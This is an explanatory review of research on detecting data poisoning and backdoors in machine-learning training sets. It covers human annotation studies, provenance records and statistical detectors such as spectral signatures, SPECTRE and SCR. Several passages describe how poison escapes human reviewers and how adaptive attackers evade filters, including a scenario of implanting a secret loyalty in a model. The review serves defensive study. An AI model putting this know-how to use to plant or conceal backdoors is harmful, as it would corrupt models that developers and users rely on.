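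To keep such a promise, a company would also have to show that its record of training data is complete. *Trustworthy AI LLM Scalability Risk Index (LSRI)* (2026) suggests entering the hashes of training datasets in an append-only log before training starts, so that nobody can rewrite the record afterwards. The log preserves what the company said it would use but doesn't prove what it used. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) notes that provenance can establish which datasets were eligible, but showing which batches were used in training requires separate cryptographic proofs. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* lists proofs for every training step as a subject for further research.

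Even a complete record would not show which data is poisoned. The Forethought author suggests that an attacker with access to a half-trained model might be able to create harmless-looking data that would corrupt it. As a precaution, the author suggests treating data generated during training with extra suspicion and admitting it only after vetting its provenance. An attacker might also test poison repeatedly against the company's filter until some got through, so the company might have to keep the filter's details secret from most of its staff.

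Nobody yet knows how much a full record of the training data would help defenders. The author proposes testing this with contests in which one team poisons a model and another tries to detect it, with and without the record. If the defenders can win only with the record, companies may need to start building it well before the danger arrives. The author expects that audits without the record will eventually be insufficient, though today's audits could probably catch a secret loyalty.

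The Forethought author suspects that leading AI companies audit their finished models but neither track their training data in this way nor reliably prevent anyone from swapping a model. The note gives no evidence for this guess. Trail of Bits' *Datasig* (2025) makes the broader claim that, after a poisoning attack, most organisations cannot identify the data they trained on. Trail of Bits is a security firm and was releasing a tool for identifying datasets, so it had an interest in describing the problem as widespread. The Forethought author thinks companies will more likely than not have a tamper-proof record by the time catastrophic poisoning becomes possible, because AI systems will by then be able to do much of the engineering.

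## What human reviewers can find in a dataset

Provenance records cannot show whether a dataset was clean when someone approved it, so people have to inspect the data itself. They can do this in three ways. Several annotators may label the same item independently, and software keeps the majority label, so one careless or dishonest annotator cannot decide the label alone. Reviewers may read the samples that software has flagged as suspicious. People may also check a small number of examples very carefully to create a trusted reference set.

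All three jobs depend on a person being able to see that something is wrong with a poisoned sample. Few researchers have tested whether people can, and most of their studies are small.

### Wrong labels and altered pictures

In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) ran one of the larger tests. They made 16 datasets of 1,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes, such as dogs and birds. They poisoned 100 images in each, using a different attack for each dataset. They then recruited 48 professional annotators from three data-labelling companies and assigned a different three to each dataset. The annotators saw each image with its label and judged whether the image was clean and matched the label.

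| What the attacker changed | Number of attacks | Share of poisoned images missed |
|---|---|---|
| Label only | 1 | 8.3% |
| Image and label | 10 | 10.8% |
| Image only | 5 | More than 86% |

The annotators also flagged 9.1% of the clean images. Flagging one image in ten at random would miss about 90% of the poisoned images, so the professional annotators did little better than chance when the labels were correct.

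*Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Tsipras, Turner and Mądry, 2019) explains why labels matter. In a standard backdoor attack, the attacker adds a trigger to pictures of various things and labels them all as, say, birds. A reviewer can notice that a "bird" is obviously something else without knowing anything about triggers. The paper also tested adding the trigger only to pictures that really belonged to the attacker's chosen class, such as real birds. This mostly failed, because the model could recognise the birds from the pictures without learning the trigger. However, the paper went on to show that clean-label backdoors can work, so effective poison does not always come with visibly wrong labels.

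It is less clear how much several annotators improve on one. Zeng and colleagues report averages for individuals, not majority decisions, but these allow a rough estimate. If annotators made mistakes independently, a majority of three would miss about 2% of the poisoned images with only a wrong label, instead of 8%, and would wrongly flag about 2% of clean images, instead of 9%. Majority voting would catch fewer of the poisoned images with correct labels, only about 5%, because each annotator catches less than 14% of them. Rejecting an image as soon as one of the three objected would catch up to 36% of these, but would also discard a quarter of the clean images. In practice, annotators probably find the same images difficult, so the gains would be smaller.

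The images were also very small. Zeng and colleagues leave open whether people would do better with sharper pictures or other subjects.

### Poisoned text

People do somewhat better with text, at least when the poison is clumsy. *The Ultimate Cookbook for Invisible Poison* (You and Lowd, 2025) compared four attacks, all using correct labels, on a program that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. Human readers missed 22% of the poisoned reviews from the most conspicuous attack and 64% from the least conspicuous. The attack that readers caught most often scored best on an automatic measure of text quality, so researchers who rely on such measures can misjudge what a person would notice.

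Other studies are smaller or more artificial:

- For *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026), researchers told 20 participants what triggers typically look like and asked them to pick the one poisoned image from each of 200 groups of five. The participants did no better than guessing.
- *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models* (2025) describes a similar test with texts and 34 participants, 18 of them graduate students in computer science. They did worse than chance when the trigger was the topic of the text, and better when it was an added sentence that did not fit.
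- In a pilot for *SteganoBackdoor* (2025), two of six PhD students found the single poisoned text among 100. The researchers drew no conclusions from such a small test.

Earlier studies were similar in size. *BITE* (2022) used five crowd workers and 200 texts for each attack, 50 of them poisoned. *Triggerless Backdoor Attack for NLP Tasks with Clean Labels* (2021) used three annotators and 200 texts, 40 of them poisoned.

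This is weak evidence for any precise rate. Most of these papers propose a new attack, so the researchers had an interest in showing that people overlook it. But the reviewers' task was easier than it would be in practice, because between 1% and 25% of the samples were poisoned and most participants knew they were looking for something odd. Someone checking a language model's pretraining data might read for weeks without seeing a poisoned document, and would probably become less attentive.

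### Reading what a detector has flagged

Software can raise the proportion of poisoned samples among those that people review. Tsipras and colleagues trained a simple classifier on 1,024 clean images and ran it on a training set of 50,000, of which 100 were poisoned and mislabelled. They ranked the images by how poorly each label matched the classifier's prediction. The 300 worst matches included about 20 poisoned images, or one in 15, compared with one in 500 in the full training set. A reviewer who checked only those 300 would have missed the other 80 or so.

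In a web-scale dataset, a much smaller share of the flagged documents is poisoned. Suppose that 250 of 100 million documents are poisoned, and that a detector catches 99% of the poisoned documents and wrongly flags 0.1% of the clean ones. It flags about 100,000 clean documents and 248 poisoned ones, so about one flagged document in 400 is poisoned. At two minutes each, one person would need about 3,300 hours to read them all, which is more than a year and a half of full-time work. Reviewers would still not see the two or three poisoned documents that the detector missed.

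The reviewers would also make mistakes. If they missed between 22% and 64% of the poisoned documents they read, as You and Lowd's readers did, between about 57 and 162 would remain in the dataset, including two or three that the detector hadn't flagged. The lower number might be harmless and the higher one might not, since 100 poisoned documents were too few for the attack to work in Souly and colleagues' experiments. Deleting every flagged document without reading it would leave only the two or three that weren't flagged.

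Reviewers still have to read documents to learn whether an attack took place and where it came from, but a sample is enough. Reading 1,200 randomly chosen flagged documents would take about 40 hours and give a reviewer a 95% chance of coming across at least one poisoned document. If the reviewer recognised only 36% of the poisoned documents, a 95% chance of identifying at least one would require reading about 3,400 documents, which would take 113 hours. A developer could have a language model read the documents first and people review only the doubtful cases, but would then depend on that model's judgement.

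### When the trusted reference set contains poison

A developer can get a reference set from a source it trusts, or have people select clean examples from the data it has collected. The second method is risky because the reviewers may accept some poisoned examples. Zeng and colleagues tested five defences with a clean reference set and then with a contaminated one.

| Defence and its purpose | Poison in the reference set | Result with a clean set | Result with the contaminated set |
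|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency Detector: finds poisoned images | 1 of 100 | 99.95% of poison found | 3.1% of poison found |
| MNTD: distinguishes poisoned models from clean ones | 10 of 1,000 | Score of 99.9 (guessing gives 50) | Score of 62.8 |
| Neural Cleanse: removes backdoors | 30 of 1,000 | 18.8% attack success | 62.7% attack success |
| I-BAU: removes backdoors | 8 of 1,000 | 12.6% attack success | 81.8% attack success |
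| MW-Net: trains a model despite wrong labels | 20 of 100 | 91.2% accuracy | 81.8% accuracy |

According to the paper's summary, less than 1% poison is enough to make a defence fail, but only the I-BAU result directly supports that. Two defences failed at exactly 1%, Neural Cleanse had 3% poison in its reference set, and MW-Net with 20% poison still did better than no defence. The Frequency Detector is the most worrying because a single mistake among 100 images made it useless.

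Human inspection would often be too inaccurate for these defences. Suppose that annotators with the error rates in the earlier study inspected a dataset that was 10% poisoned and kept every image they considered clean. About 1% of the kept images would still be poisoned if the attacker had changed only the labels, but more than 9% would be if the attacker had altered only the pictures, so inspection would barely reduce the proportion of poisoned images in the second case.

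The risk is much lower when poison is very rare. In the example with 100 million documents, 1,000 documents chosen at random would have only about a 1-in-400 chance of including any of the 250 poisoned ones, even if nobody inspected them. But the developer does not know in advance how rare the poison is, and it could be common in a small fine-tuning dataset from a dishonest contractor.

Meta-Sift, the method that Zeng and colleagues propose, selects the reference set without human inspection. It relies on the fact that a model trained only on clean data tends to make large errors on poisoned samples, because their content or labels do not fit what it has learned. Ideally, the software would try every possible way of dividing the dataset in two, train a model on one part, test it on the other, and keep the division that produced the largest errors. There are far too many divisions to try,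 so Meta-Sift uses a shortcut:

1. It trains a classifier briefly on the whole dataset.
2. A small second network gives each sample a weight between 0 and 1. The software adjusts this network so that samples on which the classifier makes large errors get low weights, and trains the classifier mainly on the samples with high weights.
3. It repeats the process from several random starting points and scores slightly cropped, rotated or blurred copies of each image.
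4. It averages the weights and keeps the highest-scoring samples from each class.

On CIFAR-10, Meta-Sift selected 1,000 images, none of them poisoned, under all 12 attacks. Five older automatic methods rarely selected a fully clean set and were sometimes worse than random selection. With a reference set from Meta-Sift, I-BAU reduced the attack success rate to 10.7%, slightly lower than with randomly chosen clean images.

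Meta-Sift assumes that fewer than half the samples in each class are poisoned. It could reliably select only about 5% of a dataset, which is enough for a reference set but too little to train a good model. The researchers tested it against adaptive attackers, who know the defence and design their poison to evade it. None of this poison got into the 1,000 images it selected. This is encouraging, but the researchers were testing their own defence, and they say a successful adaptive attack may still be possible. All the tests used images.

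### Cleaning a dataset from 22 verified examples

Most defences of this kind use only clean reference examples. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) points out that careful inspection can also confirm that some examples are poisoned, and that these are more informative. A detector with only clean examples has to flag everything unusual, while a confirmed poisoned example shows what the particular attack looks like.

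SAGE uses a neural network to measure how similar two images are. The researchers trained the network on CIFAR-100, a separate collection with 100 classes, to give images of the same class similar representations (the lists of numbers that encode inputs inside the network). They then used it unchanged on other datasets. The reference set for CIFAR-10 had 22 images: two verified clean ones from each of the ten classes and two confirmed poisoned ones.

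For every other training image, SAGE gives each of the 22 references a weight that rises steeply with its similarity to that image. The image's score is the poisoned references' share of the total weight. SAGE removes the image if the score is 0.5 or more, so the two poisoned references must together weigh at least as much as the 20 clean ones. SAGE does not train anything on the 22 references, which are too few for a reliable classifier. Checking 50,000 images took four minutes.

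The researchers first tested three attacks that aim to make a model misclassify one chosen picture, each at three strengths. The training set included 500 poisoned images with correct labels. SAGE found 480 to 500 of them on average and removed 769 to 995 images in total, less than 2% of the dataset. Between a third and a half of the removed images were clean. The attacks succeeded in 15% to 100% of trials without a defence and in at most 5% with SAGE. Each setting had only 20 trials, so 5% means one success. Models were 0.3 to 5.1 percentage points less accurate with SAGE than without a defence.

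The results for backdoors were weaker. Against four clean-label attacks, SAGE reduced the attack success rate from about 90% or more to between 13% and 46%. SAGE found only about half the poisoned images on Tiny ImageNet, a larger dataset with 200 classes, but the success rate of the one attack tested there fell from 30% to 10%.

Han and colleagues also found that the choice of clean examples mattered more than their number. In one comparison, SAGE removed about 200 clean images when it was given the same number of clean examples from every class. It removed between 1,500 and 2,200 when the examples were chosen at random, because some classes then had too few examples for comparison.

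The hardest part may be finding the first two poisoned examples. The researchers assume that a forensic expert can confirm them, but the professional annotators in the earlier study missed most poison of this kind. A detector could help, but in the example with 100 million documents, a reviewer would have to read about 800 flagged documents, which would take 27 hours, to come across two poisoned ones, and would still have to recognise them. SAGE would also need a version for text, which nobody has yet tested.

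SAGE also depends on the 20 clean examples really being clean. The researchers did not test what happens if some are poisoned, but the scoring rule gives a rough idea. Suppose one "clean" reference is actually poisoned, and a new poisoned image is equally similar to all three poisoned references. Its score can be at most two thirds, so SAGE may still remove it. If two "clean" references are poisoned, they cancel out the two marked as poisoned, and the genuine clean examples push the score below 0.5, so SAGE keeps the image. Two mislabelled references out of 22 could therefore disable the defence against that attack. An adaptive attacker might also make the poisoned samples less alike, so that two confirmed examples would be of little use in finding the rest. The researchers acknowledge this weakness but did not measure it.

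### Adding a check to automated curation

For the largest image datasets, software does nearly all the curation (choosing, checking, labelling and removing data before training). *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) describes several such systems. The one used for Meta's DINOv2 image model searched 1.2 billion web images for ones similar to those in curated collections, which produced a dataset of 142 million images. Such software selects images for relevance and variety. It still matches a poisoned picture of a dog with other dog pictures, and no person examines it.

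Gupta and Passerone propose checking images between curation and training. ImageBind, an existing model with 1.2 billion parameters, converts each image into a representation, and a simple classifier then labels the image normal or poisoned. They made 500 altered images to go with 500 normal ones, trained classifiers on between 10% and 50% of these 1,000 images, and tested them on the rest. The best of the four types of classifier made no mistakes, even when trained on only 100 images. It also performed best on two collections of face photographs not used in training. The evaluation covered 176,200 images in all.

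The detectors were good at recognising one type of alteration that was missing from their training data and worse at recognising another, but there were only 100 images of each. The researchers suggest combining several detectors, each for a different type of attack. This would help against known attacks, but a developer would need examples of each attack.

The study does not show that the check would protect a model in training. The researchers altered the images to make an already trained model misclassify them, whereas poisoning aims to change what a new model learns. They did not train a model on the altered images, with or without the check. Half the images in the main tests were altered, so the results give little indication of how many false alarms the check would raise when poisoned images are rare.

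This detector also depends on correctly verified examples. Gupta and Passerone made the altered images themselves, so they knew which ones were altered. A developer who took "normal" examples from an untrusted web collection could teach the classifier to accept any poison among them. Gupta and Passerone did not test how many such mistakes the classifier could tolerate.

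## Detecting poisoned samples as statistical outliers

A poisoned image that looks normal to a person can still have an unusual representation inside a neural network. The numbers in a representation work like coordinates on a map, so software can measure how far apart two images' representations are. Several detectors look for samples that are far from the rest of their class and remove them before the developer trains the final model.

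### Why poisoned samples might stand apart

Outlier detectors assume that clean and poisoned samples occupy different regions of the model's latent space. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) calls this assumption latent separability, and notes that every backdoor detector must assume something about the data or the attack.

A network's internal representations of poisoned samples plausibly differ from those of clean samples with the same label. Suppose an attacker adds a small yellow square to pictures of cars and labels them "cat". Nothing else in these pictures resembles a cat, so the network can learn their labels only from the square. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) argue in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* that training amplifies any feature that predicts the label well, including a trigger. The altered cars' representations then move away from those of real cats. Chen, Carvalho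 and colleagues (2018) argue similarly in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* that a real cat and an altered car get the same label for different reasons, and that this difference should be visible in the network's internal values.

Tran and colleagues' method could not detect the poison from pixels alone. When Chen and colleagues sorted handwritten digits by their pixels, they correctly classified 59% of the samples as clean or poisoned, compared with 99.97% when they used the network's internal values. A developer who uses either method therefore has to train a network on the suspect data, use it to inspect that data, and then repair the network or train again on the remaining samples.

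### Comparing a sample's label with its neighbours' labels

The simplest check is to compare a sample's label with the labels of the samples closest to it. Peri, Gupta and colleagues designed it for attacks that make a model misclassify one chosen picture, for example a particular airplane as a frog (*Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks*, 2019). The poisoned images look like frogs and carry the label "frog", but their representations lie among those of airplanes.

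For each training image, the software finds the *k* images with the closest representations. It discards the training image if its label is not the most common one among those *k*. For example, if *k* is 3 and a poisoned frog image's nearest neighbours are two airplanes and another poisoned frog, the software removes the frog image because "airplane" is the most common label.

If *k* is too small, a group of poisoned images can outvote the clean ones. Peri and colleagues expected the defence to work once *k* was more than twice the number of poisoned images. A developer does not know that number, but the experiments suggested setting *k* between one and two times the size of the largest class. Much larger values removed so many clean images that the model became less accurate.

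The team tested the check on CIFAR-10, with *k* equal to the number of images per class. Against one attack, it removed 799 of 800 poisoned images and 0.6% of the clean ones. Against a second, it removed all 510 poisoned images and 4.3% of the clean ones. Neither attack succeeded after the filtering. For comparison, the team tried removing the images furthest from the centre of their class. This caught 509 of the 510 poisoned images in the second attack but only 395 of the 800 in the first, so distance from the class centre was a much less reliable sign of poisoning than the neighbours' labels.

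These results depend on representations from a network that had already learned from clean images, and the attacker could poison only the data for a later round of training. A developer who trains from scratch on suspect data has no such network. The check also became less reliable when the class the attacker wanted misclassified was less than about 70% as large as the others, because the poisoned images then had too few clean neighbours. Copying the small class's images until the classes were equal in size largely solved this problem. Peri and colleagues present the method as a baseline and warn that it may work less well when poisoned samples do not lie among another class.

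### Splitting each class into two groups

Backdoor samples all contain the same trigger, so they may form a separate group. Chen and colleagues' method, activation clustering, looks for such a group within each class. It uses the untrusted training data and a network trained on it, and needs no human-verified examples.

The software runs every training sample through the network and records the values in the last layer before the output. For each class separately, it compresses these values to about ten numbers per sample and then runs k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, with two centres. The algorithm assigns each sample to the nearer centre, moves the centres, and repeats until the groups stop changing.

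K-means always produces two groups, as *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) points out, whether or not the class contains poison. Chen and colleagues tested three ways of deciding whether one of the groups is poisoned:

- **Retraining.** The developer trains a new model without one group and then uses it to classify that group. When the attacker had disguised nines as zeros, the new model called 90% of the removed group nines and only 1% zeros. When the removed group was clean, the model recognised 96% of it as zeros.
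- **Group size.** Clean classes split fairly evenly, with 70% to 30% the most uneven result. A class with 15% poison usually split into groups of about 85% and 15%.
- **Fit.** A measure called the silhouette score is higher when samples lie close to their own group and far from the other. Clean classes never scored above 0.11, but two of the ten poisoned classes scored only 0.10 and 0.09, so the ranges overlapped.

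Retraining gave the clearest answer but requires the most computing.

The grouping separated clean from poisoned samples with 99.97% accuracy on handwritten digits and 100% on traffic signs and film reviews. It still worked when the researchers merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class to test whether natural variety within a class would cause errors.

The method can also make human review easier, because a person can examine a whole group at once. The software displays an average picture or a mosaic for a group of images, and lists the main topic words for a group of texts. In the poisoned class of negative film reviews, the smaller group's list included the trigger and the words "good" and "fun", which are unusual in negative reviews. A developer who confirms that a group is poisoned can correct the labels and continue training. On the digits, this reduced the error rate in each class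 from about a third to less than 2%. It took 14 passes through the repaired samples, whereas training a new model took 80 passes through the full dataset.

In all these experiments, poisoned samples made up about 10% or more of the affected class. The team could not plant a backdoor in the traffic-sign model with a smaller share. If only a few of several thousand samples were poisoned, k-means would probably divide the clean samples by some natural difference, such as thick and thin handwriting, and leave the poisoned ones inside one of the groups. The 2021 overview adds that subtle triggers, such as a single altered pixel in CIFAR-10, may not separate the representations well enough for clustering.

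### Scoring samples along the direction of greatest spread

Tran and colleagues' method, spectral signatures, gives each sample a score instead of assigning it to a group. It also begins with a network trained on the untrusted data. For each class, the software computes the average representation and finds the direction in which the representations vary most. Each sample's score is

s_i = ((r_i − μ)·v)²

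where r_i is the sample's representation, μ is the class average and v is the direction of greatest spread, as an arrow of length 1. The dot gives the distance from the average along that direction, and squaring it makes the score positive on either side. The developer removes the samples with the highest scores and trains a new model on the rest.

For example, suppose a class has four clean samples with representations (0,1), (0,−1), (1,0) and (−1,0), and a poisoned one at (10,0). The average is (2,0), and the points vary most along the horizontal axis, so v is (1,0). The clean samples score 4, 4, 1 and 9, and the poisoned sample scores 64. If the developer removes the sample with the highest score, the poisoned one is removed.

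If the poisoned sample is instead at (1.5,0), the average moves to (0.3,0), and the horizontal axis is still the direction of greatest spread. The poisoned sample scores 1.44, but the clean sample at (−1,0) scores 1.69. A developer who removes only the highest-scoring sample therefore discards a clean one and keeps the poisoned one. Removing the top two would discard both. Tran and colleagues leave a similar margin by removing one and a half times as many samples as the developer thinks an attacker could have added.

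The developer therefore has to choose an upper limit for the amount of poison. The published procedure applies this limit to every class, because the developer does not know which one the attacker chose. With a limit of 250 in CIFAR-10, the software would remove 375 images (1.5 times the limit) from each of the ten classes, or 3,750 in total. At least 3,500 of these would be clean, about 7% of the clean data. The Alan Turing Institute's *Data Poisoning Detection* warns that filters with many false alarms can remove legitimate but unusual examples, such as scans of patients with a rare disease, and make a dataset less diverse.

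Tran and colleagues tested their filter on CIFAR-10 in 36 experiments with different classes and triggers, each time adding 250 or 500 poisoned images to a class of 5,000. Before filtering, the attack succeeded between 74% and nearly 100% of the time. Afterwards, its success rate was within about 1.5 percentage points of the rate at which a model trained on clean data made the same mistake. Accuracy on normal images stayed between 92% and about 93%. The filter removed every poisoned image in 20 of the experiments. In the worst case it left 57 of 250, but the backdoor still disappeared.

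The paper also proves that the scores will separate nearly all the poisoned samples from nearly all the clean ones if the squared distance between the two groups' average representations is at least 6σ²/ε. Here ε is the poisoned share of the class, and σ² is an upper limit on the variance of either group's representations in any direction. The rarer the poison is, the farther it has to be from the clean samples for the guarantee to apply. The distance between the averages has to be about 8σ when 10% of the class is poisoned, 24σ when 1% is, and 77σ when 0.1% is. If the roughly 7 million documents in the smallest dataset used by Souly and colleagues formed one class, 250 poisoned documents would require a distance of about 410σ. The method may still work when the condition does not hold.

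Researchers still use spectral signatures. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies the method to models that process computer code. The backdoors it studied worked every time, even when 1% of the training data was poisoned.

### Allowing for the natural spread of clean data

The direction of greatest spread may be unrelated to the poison. Pictures of birds, for example, may differ most in whether the background is sky or forest. If the poisoned pictures differ from the clean ones in some other direction, their outlier scores can be low. SPECTRE, a method from 2021, tries to correct this by estimating how clean data varies and adjusting for it.

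Suppose, as another example, that the clean samples are at (10,0), (−10,0), (0,1) and (0,−1), and the poisoned one is at (0,5). The poisoned sample is far from the clean ones vertically, but the spectral method scores the points along the horizontal axis because the clean samples are spread much more widely in that direction. The first two clean samples score 100 each, and the poisoned sample scores 0.

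If the defender divides every horizontal coordinate by 10, the clean samples have the same spread in both directions. The direction of greatest spread is then vertical, and the poisoned sample gets the highest score, 16, while no clean sample scores above 4. Statisticians call this rescaling whitening. The defender does not know which samples are clean, so cannot measure their spread directly. SPECTRE instead uses robust statistics, which are methods for estimating an average and a spread that a small share of extreme values has little effect on.

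SPECTRE takes the representations from a network trained on the suspect data and first tries to identify the class that the attacker targeted. It reduces that class's representations to a smaller set of directions, estimates the clean samples' average and spread, and uses these estimates to whiten the data, which means rescaling it so that clean samples vary about equally in every direction. It then gives each sample a score that can take several directions into account instead of one, and removes the highest-scoring samples, up to one and a half times the expected number of poisoned samples. Like spectral signatures, it needs an estimate of the number of poisoned samples but no verified clean examples.

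SPECTRE's developers compared it with spectral signatures on a CIFAR-10 backdoor triggered by a single pixel. About 64 poisoned images were too few for the attack to work, but with 125 it succeeded 63% of the time. Spectral signatures removed the backdoor when there were at least 512 poisoned images but failed with 64 to 256, where it sometimes made the attack more successful by removing clean images and leaving the poisoned ones. SPECTRE removed the backdoor for every number of poisoned images tested.

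This is less favourable to spectral signatures than Tran and colleagues' own results with 250 images. Their experiments used various triggers, and some seem to leave a much clearer trace than others. Success against one backdoor is therefore weak evidence that the defence will work against another, even on the same dataset.

### Attackers who know about the filter

All these methods rely on regularities in already known attacks. In 2018, Chen and colleagues saw no obvious way to evade activation clustering, because an attacker would have to make poisoned samples resemble clean ones inside a network whose design and settings the attacker did not control. They added that the question needed more work.

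Later work showed that attackers can evade such detectors. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) evaded a wide range of filters, including ones based on nearest neighbours and on the directions in which the data varies. With 3% poisoned data, they raised a spam classifier's error rate from 3% to 24%. In *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) confirmed that many known backdoors separate clean from poisoned samples, but showed that an adaptive attacker can largely prevent this and that detectors which rely on it then perform poorly.

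Koh and colleagues' attacks increased a model's errors in general, while Qi and colleagues' attacks planted backdoors. Together, the studies show that a filter's success against older attacks is little evidence that it will stop an attacker who has studied it. The filters still have some value because many attackers may use a published method without adapting it, and Koh and colleagues found that the filters they examined stopped many existing attacks.

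### Comparing samples with clean references

More recent detectors try to find poison that blends into its class. *SCR* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), short for Semantic Counterfactual Residualization, describes one that compares each sample with a small trusted reference set. It estimates what the sample's representation would have been without poison and examines how the actual representation differs.

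The attacker in this study is a contributor who can alter some of the training images and their labels but has no control over the training. The attacker wants the trained model to assign one particular label to every image that contains the trigger. The defender has all the data, controls the training and has 30 verified clean images of each class, but does not know whether any images are poisoned, how many there are, what the trigger looks like or which label the attacker chose.

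SCR first trains a network on the suspect data. For each training image, it looks for the mixture of clean references from the same class that best reproduces the image's representation. A gull over the sea may be far from the average bird, but a mixture of reference gulls can come close to it. SCR subtracts this mixture from the image's actual representation to get the residual.

Suppose a class has two references, at (0,0) and (2,0). If we ignore a small correction in the actual formula, the best mixture of them for a clean sample at (1.5,0.1) is (1.5,0), which leaves a residual of (0,0.1). Poisoned samples at (1,3) and (0.5,3.2) leave residuals of (0,3) and (0,3.2). These are large and point in the same direction, which suggests a common cause. A clean but unusual image may also leave a large residual, but we have no reason to expect that residual to point the same way.

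SCR therefore looks for a shift that many residuals in a class share. It compares the strength of this shift across classes and examines a class further only if its shift is far stronger than typical. Within such a class, it scores each image by how far its residual extends in the shared direction. It then scores the clean references the same way, leaving each one out of its own mixture, to set a threshold, and removes the images that score above it.

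Yang and colleagues tested SCR against 12 backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10 and nine each on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. Poisoned samples made up between 0.1% and 5% of the training data. They compared SCR with eight other detectors, including SPECTRE, which they gave an advantage by supplying the target class and the number of poisoned samples. Another, SAM-Beatrix, detects abnormal patterns in combinations of the model's internal values after a form of training meant to make the backdoor more visible. A third, Confusion Training, adds deliberately mislabelled clean samples during training, which makes clean samples hard for the model to learn but leaves the backdoor intact. The table gives the average true positive rate, followed by the average false positive rate.

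| Detector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | Lowest true positive rate for any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPECTRE, with extra information | 86.0% / 3.1% | 65.6% / 0.6% | 66.1% / 0.3% | 17.2% |
| SAM-Beatrix | 83.2% / 5.0% | 68.8% / 5.1% | 77.8% / 5.0% | 17.6% |
| Confusion Training | 80.3% / 2.8% | 62.0% / 1.3% | 87.0% / 1.2% | 0% |
| SCR | 99.7% / 2.0% | 99.9% / 0.4% | 99.8% / 0.2% | 98.2% |

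The last column is more informative than the averages because a developer does not know in advance which attack to expect. Each of the eight older detectors missed more than a fifth of the poison in at least one attack on each dataset. SCR found at least 98.2% of the poison every time. After the team removed the images SCR had flagged and trained new models, the average attack success rate was below 1% on all three datasets. Removing the same number of images at random from each class left the rate at about 60% or more. SCR removed nothing from the original, unpoisoned datasets.

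The low false positive rates understate the loss of clean images in the classes that SCR finds suspicious. SCR removes images only from those classes, but the rate is calculated over clean images in all classes. If the attacked class was the only suspicious one, a rate of 2.0% on CIFAR-10 means that SCR discarded about a fifth of that class's clean images. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, it would have discarded more than 40%. The retrained models were 2.3 to 3.6 percentage points less accurate on the attacked class than models trained after all the poison, and nothing else, was removed, although overall accuracy barely changed. Without the step that selects suspicious classes, SCR would have flagged 47% to 63% of all clean images.

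Thirty reference images per class can also add up to a large set, with 300 images for CIFAR-10 but 6,000 for the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet. Zeng and colleagues found that human inspection is an unreliable way to verify them. A poisoned reference image could be particularly harmful because SCR could use it to reproduce other poisoned images, which would shrink their residuals. The paper tests different numbers of references and finds that very small sets work poorly, but its sensitivity tests do not include contaminated references.

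Poisoned samples also made up about a tenth or more of the attacked class in every test, including 10% of the class when they were only 0.1% of CIFAR-100. SCR needs enough poisoned samples to estimate the direction they have in common, so these results do not show that it could find a few among thousands. The tests cover only images and attacks with a single target class, and the researchers leave attacks with several targets for future work.

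The evidence on adaptive attackers is limited. One of the 12 attacks was designed to weaken the separation that earlier detectors relied on. SCR found between 98.6% and 99.8% of its poisoned images, while SPECTRE found as few as 17%. However, that attack was not designed to evade SCR. Yang and colleagues did test one that was, but they put the results in an appendix and don't claim in the abstract or conclusion that SCR withstood it.

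## Detecting poisoned samples by how a model responds to them

Unlike outlier filters, which measure where a sample lies relative to others, some detectors measure how a sample affects a model or how the model responds to it. They test whether adding the sample to the training data lowers accuracy, how quickly the model learns it, or whether random noise changes the model's prediction. In principle, these tests can expose poisoned samples whose representations resemble those of other samples in their class.

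### Training with and without each sample

The most direct test is Reject on Negative Impact, which excludes samples that reduce accuracy. Nelson and co-authors proposed this method in 2008, and it is included in NIST's taxonomy.

The computation needed for leave-one-out testing grows quickly with the dataset. To test each of *n* samples, a developer has to train one model on the full dataset and another *n* models that each leave out one sample. Each run also takes longer when there is more data, so doubling the dataset roughly quadruples the total work. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (Zhao and Wressnegger, 2025) reports that one ordinary training run on CIFAR-10's 50,000 images took 0.52 hours on a single graphics processor. At that speed, leaving out every image in turn would take 26,000 hours, or about three years. For the 100,000 images of Tiny ImageNet, where one run took 3.19 hours,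 it would take 36 years. Training on small random subsets would be much faster, but a sample may affect a model's accuracy differently in a small subset than in the full dataset.

The test is also unsuited to backdoors, because poisoned samples that don't reduce ordinary accuracy would usually pass. Even testing for the backdoor itself would reveal little if only one of 250 poisoned samples were removed, because training on the other 249 would still produce the same behaviour.

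### Samples that a model learns too quickly

Later methods train only a few models and use them to compare all the samples. Many rely on loss, the measure of error that training reduces. For a classifier, loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to a sample's label. A loss of 0 means the model gives the label a probability of 100%, and a loss of 0.5 means a probability of about 61%.

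Li, Koren and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with each of nine attacks and recorded the loss during training. In every case, the loss fell much faster on the poisoned images than on the clean ones, and for six of the attacks the loss on poisoned images was close to zero after two passes through the data. A trigger is a simple clue that always goes with the same label, whereas ordinary images of a bird, for example, vary and take longer to learn. The researchers argue that attackers can't easily avoid this, because a trigger that is harder to learn makes the attack weaker or requires more poison.

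Simply deleting the samples with a low loss does not work well. Some poisoned samples still have a high loss early on, and a strong attack can succeed with only 50 or 100 that the filter misses. Later in training, many clean samples have a low loss too. Anti-Backdoor Learning therefore widens the gap first:

1. The software trains on all the data, but whenever a sample's loss falls below 0.5, it reverses the usual adjustment and pushes the loss back up. Clean samples tend to stay near 0.5, while the loss on many poisoned samples falls too fast for this to hold it there.
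2. When the average loss has settled, the software isolates the 1% of samples with the lowest loss.
3. It continues training on the other 99% and at the same time increases the loss on the isolated samples. This second part, called unlearning, makes the model less likely to give those samples their labels.

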